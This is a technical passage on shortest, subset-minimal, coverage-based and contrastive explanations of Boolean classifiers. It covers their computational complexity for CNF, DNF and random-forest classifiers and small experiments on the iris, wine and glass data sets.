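The difference also appears in real data, but it is smaller. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of a US House member from 16 votes. One Republican's record had 30 PI-explanations. The two shortest used nine votes each, and both included "no" votes, so both have size 18 as formulas and the tie-break does not separate them. The classifier's decisions had 506 PI-explanations in total, each using between 9 and 13 votes. For this classifier, a subset-minimal explanation is at most four votes longer than the shortest one, but even the shortest uses more than half of the votes.

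### A classifier that ignores its input

Suppose the bank rejects everybody. An explanation must be false of the applicant and true of everyone the bank accepts. Since the bank accepts nobody, any formula that is false of the applicant qualifies, and the shortest is a single feature that the applicant lacks. An applicant without a guarantor could receive the explanation q, "a guarantor is required". This is true of everyone the bank accepts only because it accepts nobody, and finding a guarantor would not help. An applicant with all three features would receive ¬p, ¬q or ¬r, which would wrongly imply that, for example, having a steady income led to the rejection.

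The problem arises because the language has no formula for "always true" or "always false". A subconjunction needs at least one literal, even when none is relevant. Sufficient reasons avoid this problem because a set of feature values can be empty. For a constant classifier, Darwiche and Hirth's definition gives the empty set, which means that nothing about the applicant affected the decision.

Adding two constants, ⊤ for "always true" and ⊥ for "always false", solves the problem if they are shorter than a propositional symbol. In *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* they have size 0. The shortest explanation of the universal rejection is then ⊥, a requirement that nobody can meet. If the constants had size 1, they would be no shorter than the irrelevant features. Explanations of other classifiers don't change, because ⊤ and ⊥ disappear from any longer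 formula when we simplify it.

Many authors, including Marques-Silva and Huang and colleagues, assume that the classifier is not constant. This assumption is reasonable for a trained and tested classifier, but it can be hard to verify for an arbitrary formula. Two inputs with different decisions prove that a formula is not constant, but no known fast method always finds such a pair.

### Features that constrain one another

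Condition (2) covers every assignment, including those that describe no actual case. Suppose a loan form has the features a, "the loan runs for more than two years", and b, "the loan runs for more than one year". No loan has a without b, but the definition still requires the guarantee to hold for assignments that make a true and b false.

Restricting the guarantee to possible inputs can shorten an explanation. If the bank flags every loan for which a ∨ b is true, explaining why it did not flag a six-month loan requires both ¬a and ¬b. Among possible loans, ¬b is enough, because it implies ¬a. We can add this restriction without changing the definition of the special explanation problem. Let C be a formula true of exactly the possible inputs. To explain an acceptance, we replace the classifier φ by ¬C ∨ φ, and to explain a rejection, by C ∧ φ. The lemma still applies.

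But *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that the restriction can also produce explanations containing features that the classifier never uses. Suppose the bank accepts exactly the loans with ¬a. Among possible loans, ¬b also guarantees acceptance, since every loan of at most one year is also at most two years long. So ¬a and ¬b are both subset-minimal explanations of why the bank accepted the six-month loan, and they have the same size.

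Choosing the shortest explanation can rule out the correct one. Suppose the bank accepts people who have a steady income and a guarantor, p ∧ q, and gives gold cards only to customers who have both. For a cardholder, the shortest explanation of the acceptance is "has a gold card", which has size 1, although the classifier does not use this property. The correct explanation, p ∧ q, has size 3.

The number of explanations can also be very large. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier uses only the last of n features, and a constraint makes this feature true exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the other features are true. With n = 21 and all features true, there are 184,756 subset-minimal explanations that each list ten of the other features, plus one that lists only the last feature.

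To address this, Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another explanation's coverage strictly contains its own. This rule eliminates "has a gold card" in favor of p ∧ q, provided that some people with an income and a guarantor have no gold card. It also eliminates ¬b in favor of ¬a, and the 184,756 explanations in favor of the single feature. Cooper and Amgoud call the remaining explanations coverage-based PI-explanations.

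Two further steps remove duplicates. A minimal coverage-based explanation contains no superfluous literals. If several minimal explanations have the same coverage, as when two features are always true together, a preferred explanation is a single representative of the group. Any representative is allowed, so one could pick the shortest, using formula size only to choose among explanations with the same coverage.

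Coverage-based explanations require more computation than sufficient reasons alone. Checking that a set of feature values is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Checking that a sufficient reason is also coverage-based means ruling out every alternative with larger coverage. Cooper and Amgoud proved this problem Π₂ᵖ-complete, where Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems obtained by swapping the yes and no answers of problems in Σ₂ᵖ. With n features, n such checks are enough to find one coverage-based explanation, and another 2n satisfiability checks are enough to make it minimal.

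Cooper and Amgoud also define versions that consider only a sample of inputs and can be computed in polynomial time. These can contradict each other on inputs outside the sample. For example, a mouse might yield the explanation that an animal is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle the explanation that an animal is not a mammal because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both. Explanations that hold for all possible inputs cannot contradict each other this way, since the classifier would have to classify the same animal in two different ways.

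### Equally short explanations

Even when all inputs are possible, a decision may have several shortest explanations, any of which satisfies the definition. Huang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts when at least two of three features are true. If all three are true, each pair of features is a shortest explanation. Two applicants with identical features could therefore receive different explanations, both correct.

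When a decision has several shortest explanations, whoever explains it can choose the most convenient one. Darwiche and Hirth describe a university that admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and meet at least one of four other conditions: having applied before, having high grades, having work experience or coming from a rich town. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich town, but she has no work experience and has not applied before. "Exam and grades" and "exam and rich town" are both shortest explanations of her admission, each of size 3. The university could always give the first, so that nobody would learn from the explanation that home town matters.

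One response is to report all the reasons together. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its subset-minimal sufficient reasons. For Susan it is "passed the exam, and has high grades or comes from a rich town". For an acceptance, the complete reason is also an interpolant between σ and φ, so it was already a candidate explanation, excluded only because of its length. It can be as long as the classifier. For the input (1,1,0) of the running example, it is (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬r), which is equivalent to φ. For the Republican's voting record, it would combine 30 explanations of at least nine votes each. Darwiche and Ji showed that, for a broad class of complete reasons, finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard when the complete reason is already known.

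Huang and colleagues instead ask about individual features. A feature is necessary if it occurs in every subset-minimal explanation of the decision, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. For Susan, the exam is necessary, and the grades and the home town are relevant. In the two-of-three example, all three features are relevant and none is necessary.

We can test whether a feature is necessary with a single check. We fix all the other features at their current values, and the feature is necessary exactly when those values don't guarantee the decision. For someone who suspects discrimination, it is more useful to know whether a feature is relevant, but this is harder to determine. For classifiers in DNF, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Checking only the shortest explanations is not enough, because a relevant feature may occur only in longer ones. In Shih and colleagues'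 example of a university admissions classifier, a first-time applicant has work experience, good grades and a pass in the entrance exam. The shortest explanation of the decision is work experience and grades. The exam and the first application occur only in the two other subset-minimal explanations, which have three features each.

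## How hard the special explanation problem is

Hardness results concern the special explainability problem, which asks whether there is an explanation of size at most k. Solving it repeatedly in a binary search over k gives the size of the shortest explanation. With 68 features, that size is at most 136, so the search needs to test only eight values of k. Jaakkola and colleagues proved that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for propositional logic.

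### A choice and a check

The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. At least one shortest explanation of an acceptance is a subconjunction of the input's literals, so the problem is to decide whether there is a subconjunction χ of size at most k such that every assignment that makes χ true also makes the classifier true. For a rejection, every assignment that makes χ true must make the classifier false. Both conditions consist of a "there exists" followed by a "for all", and evaluating χ and the classifier on a given assignment takes polynomial time.

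The problem is hard both because n features give 2ⁿ subsets of literals to choose from and because checking even one subset is a coNP question. The hardness proof shows that every problem in Σ₂ᵖ can be translated into a search for a short explanation, so a method that avoids either difficulty is unlikely to exist.

### The reduction

The proof starts from an arbitrary question of the form

∃p₁ … ∃pₙ ∀q₁ … ∀qₘ θ

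and constructs a classifier, an input and a bound k such that an explanation of size at most k exists exactly when the answer is yes. Choosing truth values for the p's has to correspond to choosing literals for the explanation.

There is an obstacle. A subconjunction contains only literals that are true of the input. If p₁ is true of the input, an explanation can fix p₁ as true or leave it open, but it cannot fix p₁ as false. Jaakkola and colleagues therefore give each pᵢ a twin, a new symbol pᵢ′ that stands for the choice "pᵢ is false". The input makes every symbol true, including the twins. Putting pᵢ into the explanation means choosing "true" for pᵢ, and putting pᵢ′ in means choosing "false". The classifier is

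γ = (p₁ ∨ p₁′) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ∨ pₙ′) ∧ (θ ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₁′) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ pₙ′))

and the bound is k = 2n − 1, the size of a conjunction of n symbols without negations. The size of γ is that of θ plus 8n, so a computer can write it down quickly. The all-ones input makes γ true whatever θ is, because it makes each symbol and its twin true together.

An explanation must include at least one symbol from every pair to satisfy the first n clauses, and the bound allows at most one from each. The last bracket requires θ to be true unless some symbol and its twin are both true. This exception is necessary because p₁ can still be true when an explanation contains p₁′. Assignments that make both true don't correspond to any choice of values, so they satisfy γ as long as they satisfy the first n clauses.

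Suppose first that the answer to the original question is yes, and take values for the p's that make θ true for all values of the q's. Let χ contain pᵢ if its chosen value is "true" and pᵢ′ if it is "false". Then χ has n symbols and size 2n − 1. Any assignment that makes χ true satisfies all the front clauses. If the assignment makes some symbol and its twin both true, it also satisfies the last bracket. Otherwise each pᵢ has its chosen value, so θ is true. Either way γ is true, so χ is an explanation.

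Now suppose that there is an explanation of size at most 2n − 1. By the lemma, there is also a subconjunction χ of at most that size, which has at most n symbols. If χ contained neither pᵢ nor pᵢ′, we could make both false and γ would be false, so χ contains at least one symbol from each pair. Since χ has at most n symbols, it contains exactly one from each pair and none of the q's. We give each pᵢ the value that χ selects, its twin the opposite value, and the q's any values. This assignment makes χ true, so it makes γ true. No pᵢ has the same value as its twin, so the last bracket can be true only if θ is true. Since the q's were arbitrary, the answer to the original question is yes.

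We apply the construction to two questions with n = 1, where the bound is 1 and the explanation must be a single symbol. For ∃p∀q (p ∨ q), the classifier is (p ∨ p′) ∧ ((p ∨ q) ∨ (p ∧ p′)). For ∃p∀q q, it is (p ∨ p′) ∧ (q ∨ (p ∧ p′)). The table shows the result for each candidate explanation, with counterexamples in the order (p, p′, q).

| Candidate | ∃p∀q (p ∨ q) | ∃p∀q q |
|---|---|---|
| p | explanation | fails at (1,0,0) |
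| p′ | fails at (0,1,0) | fails at (0,1,0) |
| q | fails at (0,0,1) | fails at (0,0,1) |

The answer to the first question is yes, and the explanation p gives the right choice, "make p true". The answer to the second is no, because no value of p can make q true. The classifier in the second question accepts exactly when at least two of the three symbols are true, so its shortest explanations are pairs of symbols, which have size 3.

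Explaining a rejection is just as hard as explaining an acceptance. If we swap ∧ with ∨ throughout a classifier and 0 with 1 throughout its input, an acceptance becomes a rejection. Swapping ∧ with ∨ in an explanation of the acceptance then gives an equally large explanation of the rejection. For the running example p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r) and the input (1,1,0), the swap produces the classifier p ∨ (q ∧ ¬r), which rejects (0,0,1). The explanation p ∧ q becomes p ∨ q, which the new classifier requires and this input does not satisfy.

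The special explainability problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so no polynomial-time method can find shortest explanations unless P equals NP. Satisfiability solvers are good at NP problems, and people usually use them by translating a problem into a single formula. Any NP-complete problem can be translated this way in polynomial time, but if the special explainability problem could be, NP would equal Σ₂ᵖ, which few experts expect.

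### Umans's theorem and classifiers in DNF

In 2001 Christopher Umans proved that a problem called shortest implicant core is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which looks like the same result. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (2013) defines the problem as follows. Given a DNF formula, a set C of literals that entails it and a number k, is there a subset of C with k literals that still entails the formula?

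The set C does not have to mention every feature, whereas an explanation problem starts from a complete input. This makes a difference to the answers. Take the formula

(a ∧ b ∧ x) ∨ (c ∧ d ∧ ¬x)

and let C be {a, b, c, d}. C entails the formula, because x is either true or false and C takes care of both cases. No three of the four literals are enough, so for k = 3 the answer is no. To turn this into a question about explaining a decision, we have to give x a value. If x is true, then a ∧ b ∧ x is an explanation with three literals. If x is false, then c ∧ d ∧ ¬x is one. Whichever value we pick, the answer changes to yes.

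Jaakkola and colleagues state in the journal version of their paper that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for classifiers in DNF. The classifier γ does not prove this, because multiplying out its front clauses can produce 2ⁿ or more terms. In his 2023 talk, Jaakkola instead starts from Umans's theorem and says the missing step is to show that shortest implicant core stays hard when C gives a value to every feature.

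One remedy is to make the additional features too expensive to use. In the example, replace x by four copies x₁, …, x₄, and treat x as true only when all four are true. The formula becomes

(a ∧ b ∧ x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (c ∧ d ∧ ¬x₁) ∨ … ∨ (c ∧ d ∧ ¬x₄).

On the all-ones input, three literals cannot fix all four copies, so x could still take either value. The shortest explanation is again a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ d.

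The same device turns γ into a DNF of reasonable length. We may assume that θ is a DNF, since the ∃∀ question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even with this restriction. Then γ is a conjunction of n + 1 parts, the n front clauses and the last bracket, each of which is a short DNF. We number the parts from 1 to n + 1 and add n switches. The new classifier accepts if, for some j, switch j − 1 is on, switch j is off and part j is true, where switch 0 counts as always on and switch n + 1 as always off. Because the first of these is on and the last is off, some switch that is on is immediately followed by one that is off, so every setting selects at least one part. For each part, there is also a setting that selects only that part. An explanation that leaves all the switches open must therefore guarantee every part, and hence γ.

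Finally, we replace each switch by n + 1 copies and count the switch as on only if all its copies are true, so an explanation with n literals can't fix a switch. Each term of the resulting DNF consists of all the copies of one switch, one negated copy of the next switch and a term from one part, so the number of terms stays polynomial.

This step has caused trouble in other proofs. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) point out a technical gap in an earlier proof for sufficient reasons with as few features as possible, and note that similar proofs share it. They give a new proof, also starting from Umans's problem, which they believe is the first to address the gap. Jaakkola had stated the theorem for DNF classifiers in a November 2023 talk, but only outlined the argument.

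### Acceptances and refusals

For classifiers in CNF, explaining an acceptance is easier. Clauses that contain both a symbol and its negation are always true and can be ignored. A conjunction of literals entails any other clause only if it contains one of that clause's literals. An explanation is therefore a set of the input's literals that includes at least one from each remaining clause. In the running example, the clauses are p and q ∨ ¬r, so an explanation for the input (1,1,0) must include p and either q or ¬r, which gives p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬r.

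Checking such a selection takes one pass through the clauses, so the problem is in NP. Jaakkola and colleagues proved it NP-complete by reducing the dominating set problem to it. The dominating set problem is to decide whether a given graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices. A set of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside it is adjacent to one inside it.

Imagine four villages A, B, C and D along a road, and suppose that every village needs a fire station of its own or one in a neighbouring village. The reduction introduces one feature per village and one clause per village, listing the places where a station would serve it:

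| Village | Clause |
|---|---|
| A | a ∨ b |
| B | a ∨ b ∨ c |
| C | b ∨ c ∨ d |
| D | c ∨ d |

The input makes all four features true, and an explanation of why it is accepted is a choice of villages where stations would serve everyone. One station is not enough, because no symbol occurs in all four clauses. For example, b is missing from D's clause and c from A's. Two stations are enough if they are at B and C, A and C, A and D, or B and D, so the shortest explanations have size 3. In general, k stations suffice exactly when there is an explanation of size 2k − 1.

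The classifier in this reduction contains no negations, so the problem is NP-hard even for classifiers in which having an additional feature never changes a positive decision to a negative one. For such classifiers, the problem is also in NP, whether or not they are in CNF, because one can check a conjunction of positive literals by setting all the other features to false and evaluating the classifier once.

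For rejections by a CNF classifier, however, deciding whether there is an explanation of size 1 is coNP-hard. Let α be any CNF formula that is false when all its features are true, add a new feature q, and let the classifier be α ∧ ¬q. The classifier rejects an applicant who has every feature except q. An explanation must be false of this applicant, so the only possible explanation of size 1 is q. But q is an explanation only if everyone the classifier accepts has q, and the classifier accepts only people without q. So q explains the rejection exactly when the classifier accepts nobody, which means that α is unsatisfiable.

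That was the result in 2022. The later theorem about DNF classifiers gives the exact answer, since swapping ∧ and ∨ turns acceptance by a DNF into rejection by a CNF. The same swap also converts the easier case.

| Classifier | Explaining an acceptance | Explaining a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| CNF | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| DNF | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| any formula | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

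If a bank has to explain only its refusals, the difficulty depends on the form of its classifier. Refusals are easier to explain than approvals if the classifier is a DNF, meaning a list of profiles that qualify for a loan, and harder if it is a CNF, meaning a list of requirements. With a DNF, the explanation has to cite enough of the applicant's feature values to conflict with every profile, which is simple to check.

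The second half of this may seem odd, because a list of requirements is exactly what one would want for explaining a refusal. The bank can cite any requirement that the applicant fails, and this is a correct explanation that takes no effort to find. The trouble is that it may not be the shortest. Let g stand for "has a guarantor", s for "has savings" and h for "owns a home", and suppose the requirements are

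(g ∨ s ∨ h) ∧ (g ∨ s ∨ ¬h).

An applicant with none of the three fails the first requirement, so that requirement is an explanation of size 5. Everyone who meets both requirements has a guarantor or savings, so g ∨ s is also an explanation, of size 3. A short requirement can follow from several clauses together without being one of them, so finding it requires searching the consequences of the whole formula.

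Converting the classifier to the more convenient form can make it exponentially longer, so this is not a general solution. A decision tree avoids the problem because its paths give a short formula of each kind.

### Bounded versions, modal logic and random forests

Jaakkola and colleagues also give parameterized versions of their problems, which are NP-complete. These versions therefore don't require the general validity test that puts the full problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

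Limiting the length of the explanation, by contrast, reduces the search but leaves the validity test as hard as before. If the length is at most a fixed k, the number of candidates is polynomial in the number of features, and the problem is in coNP. However, the number of candidates grows quickly with k. For 68 features, there are about 121 million subconjunctions with up to six literals. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* proves that shortest implicant core, with k as the parameter, is complete for ∃ᵏ∀*, a class named for a choice limited to k items followed by an unrestricted "for all". This is evidence that even for small k, the problem can't be efficiently translated into a single satisfiability question.

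Since the definition of explanation applies to any logic, the hardness proof carries over to richer ones. In modal logic, a model contains several possible worlds, and the formula □α is true in a world if α is true in every world accessible from it. The system S5 divides the worlds into groups, and the worlds accessible from a given world are exactly those in its group. Logicians use S5 to reason about knowledge. The worlds in a group are the ones an observer cannot tell apart, and □α means that the observer knows α.

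The special explainability problem for S5 is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is in Σ₂ᵖ because validity in S5 is in coNP, as in propositional logic, so we can guess an explanation and check it as before. For hardness, we can reuse the classifier γ on a model with a single world. Allowing boxes does not make a shorter explanation possible, because □α and α have the same value in such a model, so deleting every box from a modal explanation leaves a propositional explanation that is at most as long. The same argument works for many other logics with an NP-complete satisfiability problem.

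A more practical consequence of the DNF theorem concerns random forests. Jaakkola's talk describes how to turn a DNF t₁ ∨ … ∨ tₘ into a forest with 2m trees. Each of the first m trees is small and computes one term by testing its literals one after another. The other m trees always accept. If at least one term is true, at least m + 1 trees accept, which is a majority. If no term is true, only m trees accept, which is half and so not a majority.

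For the running example, the DNF (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬r) has two terms, so the forest has four trees. The input (1,1,0) makes both terms true and gets four votes. The input (1,1,1) makes one term true and gets three, while (1,0,1) gets only the two automatic votes, and the forest rejects it. (With m − 1 automatic trees in place of m, the total is odd and ties cannot occur.)

The forest and the DNF make the same decision on every input, so they have the same explanations. Finding the shortest explanation for a random forest is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even though every tree in this construction is very easy to read. Bassan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for finding sufficient reasons with the fewest features, in forests and in other ensembles of simple models.

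### Settling for a subset-minimal reason

The deletion procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues finds a subset-minimal reason, which may not be the shortest, and needs only one entailment check per feature. A satisfiability solver can perform each check in a single call by looking for an input that has the remaining feature values but gets the opposite decision. If no such input exists, the procedure deletes the literal being tested.

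Using the deletion procedure instead of finding the shortest explanation lowers the difficulty by about one level in each case. Where finding the shortest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the deletion procedure needs n queries of the kind solvers handle well. Where it is NP-complete because the entailment check is easy, as for acceptances by a CNF classifier, the deletion procedure runs in polynomial time. *Hard to Explain* (2024) notes that the same holds for decision trees.

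The result still guarantees the decision for every input that satisfies it, and the bank can easily show an applicant that every part of it is needed. For each feature value in the explanation, the bank describes a person who shares the other values in the explanation but gets the opposite decision. In the running example, the explanation p ∧ q of the acceptance of (1,1,0) needs p because φ rejects (0,1,0), and it needs q because φ rejects (1,0,1). To show that an explanation is the shortest possible, the bank would have to rule out every smaller set of features, and nobody knows how to do this in general with a short list of examples.

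The procedure does not guarantee any useful limit on the explanation's length. For the classifier x₀ ∨ (x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ) with every feature true, it can return n literals when one is enough.

A fast method that always comes close to the shortest explanation would be a useful compromise. For shortest implicant core, however, Umans showed that for some constant δ > 0, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even to find a solution within a factor n^δ of the shortest, where n is the length of the instance. For acceptances by a CNF classifier, a fast greedy method does have a good guarantee. Instead of removing literals from the input, it builds an explanation by repeatedly adding the input literal that occurs in the most clauses not yet covered. With m clauses, it uses at most 1 + ln m times as many literals as necessary, which is less than eight times as many for a thousand clauses. For x₀ ∨ (x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ), written as the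 CNF (x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ … ∧ (x₀ ∨ xₙ) with n at least 2, it picks x₀ first and stops.

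## Contrastive explanations: why this and not that?

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have led to an approval, which a sufficient reason does not always show. In the running example φ = p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r), the applicant (0,0,1) has no steady income, no guarantor and a missed payment. The shortest sufficient reason for the refusal is the lack of a steady income. But gaining one would not be enough, because φ also rejects (1,0,1). The applicant would need a steady income and either a guarantor or a clean payment record.

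### What would have to change

A contrastive reason for a decision is a set of features such that changing some or all of their values, with every other feature fixed, can change the decision. For the accepted input (1,1,0), {p} is a contrastive reason because φ rejects (0,1,0). Changing only q gives (1,0,0) and changing only r gives (1,1,1), both of which φ accepts. Changing both q and r gives (1,0,1), which φ rejects, so {q,r} is also a contrastive reason. The subset-minimal contrastive reasons are {p} and {q,r}.

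| Input (p,q,r) | Decision | Subset-minimal sufficient reasons | Subset-minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | accepted | {p,q}, {p,r} | {p}, {q,r} |
| (1,0,1) | rejected | {q,r} | {q}, {r} |
| (0,0,1) | rejected | {p}, {q,r} | {p,q}, {p,r} |

In every row, each list of reasons determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element of each set. The minimal hitting sets of {p} and {q,r} are {p,q} and {p,r}, which are the sufficient reasons for (1,1,0). Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {p,q} and {p,r} are {p} and {q,r}. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this duality holds in general.

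To see why, suppose that a set X of features shares no feature with some contrastive reason Y. Then we can change the decision by changing features in Y while keeping X fixed, so X is not sufficient. Now suppose that X shares a feature with every contrastive reason. Any change that alters the decision changes all the features of some subset-minimal contrastive reason, so it changes a feature in X. Keeping X fixed therefore keeps the decision fixed. The other direction is similar. Changing features in Y can alter the decision exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient, which means that every sufficient reason has a feature in Y.

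Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues derived the result from a theorem about diagnosing faulty systems that Reiter proved in the 1980s. Suppose we require a different decision and also require each feature to keep its current value, which is impossible. A minimal set of these feature requirements that rules out a different decision is a sufficient reason, and a minimal set whose removal makes a different decision possible is a contrastive reason.

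An input can have far more subset-minimal reasons of one kind than of the other. For example, the CNF (p₁ ∨ q₁) ∧ … ∧ (p₃₀ ∨ q₃₀) accepts the input that makes every feature true. Rejection requires making both symbols of some clause false, so there are 30 subset-minimal contrastive reasons, one per clause. A subset-minimal sufficient reason contains exactly one symbol from each clause, so there are 2³⁰ of them.

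Some authors call contrastive reasons "counterfactual explanations", but Marques-Silva points out that the two can differ. For example, when features have more than two values, the contrastive reason {loan duration} identifies only what to change, while a counterfactual also gives the new duration.

### A reason for each side and a shared context

A contrastive reason identifies what to change but does not explain why the actual decision came out as it did. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define explanations that answer both halves of the question "Why P and not Q?". Let φ be a formula for class P and ψ a formula for class Q. An answer usually consists of three formulas:

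- θ, which together with χ guarantees P and excludes Q
- θ′, which together with χ guarantees Q and excludes P
- χ, the context that the two reasons share

The total size of the three formulas must be as small as possible, with ties broken in favor of the largest χ. The size of a formula is the number of occurrences of feature symbols in it, so ¬q ∧ r has size 2.

The contrastive explanation problem compares two actual inputs. Given descriptions S and S′ of the inputs, the answer must satisfy

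S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ and S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ.

Suppose we ask why the bank accepted (1,1,0) but rejected (1,0,1). Here φ is the running example and ψ is ¬φ. One answer is θ = q, θ′ = ¬q ∧ r and χ = p, with total size 4. This means that both applicants have a steady income, but the accepted one has a guarantor, while the rejected one has none and missed a payment.

Income plays no part in the rejection, since ¬q ∧ r alone guarantees it. Income is in the context because moving p from θ to χ enlarges χ without changing the total. Geibinger and colleagues also discuss a measure that counts χ twice, once for each reason. Under that measure, p would stay in θ.

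The global contrastive explanation problem compares two whole classes instead of two inputs. It requires θ ∧ χ to be equivalent to φ ∧ ¬ψ, and θ′ ∧ χ to be equivalent to ¬φ ∧ ψ. For example, let φ be true when exactly two of p, q and r are true, and ψ when exactly one is. If the answer has to be in CNF, it is

- θ = (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) ∧ (q ∨ r), "at least two are true"
- θ′ = (¬p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬r), "at least two are false"
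- χ = (p ∨ q ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r), "at least one is true and at least one is false"

Geibinger and colleagues proved that such CNF answers always separate differences from similarities. Every clause of χ holds throughout both classes, and every clause of θ holds throughout P but fails somewhere in Q. If a clause of θ held throughout both classes, we could move it to χ and get a larger context without making the answer longer overall.

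This problem is useful mainly for classifiers with at least three classes. If there are only two, ψ is ¬φ and every input belongs to one of them. The context must then be true of every input, so the problem is just to shorten φ and ¬φ separately.

The minimal separator problem is to find a single difference between the classes, a shortest θ with φ ⊨ θ ⊨ ¬ψ. In the example, "at least two are true" is a separator. It has six variable occurrences in CNF but five when written as (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ (p ∨ q)). A separator is an interpolant, and the special explanation problem for an accepted input is to find a separator between that input and all inputs the classifier rejects, but with a different size measure.

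The remaining two problems are for someone who has only one input S and asks why it is in P and not in Q. The counterfactual contrastive explanation problem keeps the conditions of the contrastive explanation problem but drops S′:

S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ and θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ.

Since a contradiction entails everything, θ′ ∧ χ must also be satisfiable whenever S is. The counterfactual difference problem keeps these conditions and also requires θ ∧ χ to be equivalent to S.

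Neither problem has an answer if Q is part of P. For example, a bank customer might ask, "Why did you approve me but not give me a gold card?" when only approved customers can get gold cards. Geibinger and colleagues handle such questions by replacing φ with φ ∧ ¬ψ, which here means "approved without a gold card".

### The pelican and the seagull

Geibinger and colleagues use two simple classifiers for seabirds to show how the two counterfactual problems differ. A bird is a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It is a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a white body and webbed feet or a grey wing. The example bird has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet, is not small and has no grey wing. The contrastive question is why it is a pelican and not a seagull.

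| | Counterfactual difference | Counterfactual contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| θ | pouch | pouch |
| θ′ | small | ¬pouch ∧ small ∧ grey wing |
| χ | (¬pouch ∨ ¬small) ∧ white body ∧ webbed feet ∧ ¬grey wing | always true |
| Total size | 7 | 4 |
| Features to change | 2 | 3 |

In the difference problem, the goal is to find the fewest changes that would have made the bird a seagull. It would have had to be small and have no pouch, and these two changes are enough because it already has the white body and webbed feet of a seagull. In the contrastive version, the goal is to find short reasons. The bird would then also need a grey wing, which is a third change but gives a shorter reason for being a seagull, since "grey wing" is one symbol and "white body and webbed feet" is two.

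The clause ¬pouch ∨ ¬small is an odd result of preferring a large context. Together with θ it implies that the bird is not small, and together with θ′ that it has no pouch. Writing θ = pouch ∧ ¬small and θ′ = ¬pouch ∧ small would be clearer and would also give a total of 7, but this version is ruled out because its context has only three symbols instead of five.

### Why the difference problem finds the smallest change

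Geibinger and colleagues proved that whenever S gives a value to every feature and the answer is in CNF, θ′ ∧ χ describes a complete input that belongs to Q and not to P, and no such input differs from S in fewer features. If ψ is ¬φ, the changed features form a minimum contrastive reason.

We prove this by counting symbols. Suppose there are n features and d of them change. Every feature must occur in the answer at least once, since θ ∧ χ describes S completely. A feature that changes must occur at least twice, because θ ∧ χ has to imply its old value and θ′ ∧ χ its new value. The total size is therefore at least n + d. We can reach this total by putting the old values of the changed features in θ, their new values in θ′ and all the other values in χ. Since n is fixed, the smallest answer is one that changes the fewest features.

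For the input (1,1,0) of the running example, changing p gives θ = p, θ′ = ¬p and χ = q ∧ ¬r, with size 3 + 1 = 4. Using the contrastive reason {q,r} would give an explanation of size 5. The theorem does not hold for subset-minimal contrastive reasons in general, since {q,r} is subset-minimal but never appears in the answer.

### Complexity

Explaining a contrast is about as hard as explaining a single decision. Geibinger and colleagues proved that deciding whether an answer of total size at most k exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the contrastive, global and separator problems in propositional logic. The contrastive and separator problems are hard because both include the special explainability problem, itself hard, as a special case. For the global problem, they let φ be a contradiction. Then θ′ ∧ χ has to be equivalent to ψ, and finding the shortest CNF equivalent to a given one was already known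 to be Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

They proved that simplified versions of the two counterfactual problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In these versions, S fixes the values of some features, and each part of the answer is a conjunction of literals. They left the complexity of the unrestricted versions open.

The hardness proof for the simplified versions relies on features that S leaves open, because the answer has to hold whatever values those features take. If S fixes every feature, the difference problem becomes easier. By the theorem on smallest changes, we only need to decide whether some input within a given distance of S belongs to Q and not to P. We can check a proposed input by evaluating both formulas, so this case is in NP.

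### Flowers, wine and glass

Geibinger and colleagues implemented the global problem and both counterfactual problems in answer set programming, a language for describing search problems to a general-purpose solver. They trained decision trees on three public data sets, about iris flowers, wines and types of glass. For each tree, they picked two classes and one test item at random. They used the yes-or-no tests in the tree as features. The sizes below come from counting symbols in the formulas they report.

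| Data set | Features | Size of global answer | Size of counterfactual contrastive answer | Size of counterfactual difference answer | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Wine | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Glass | 7 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

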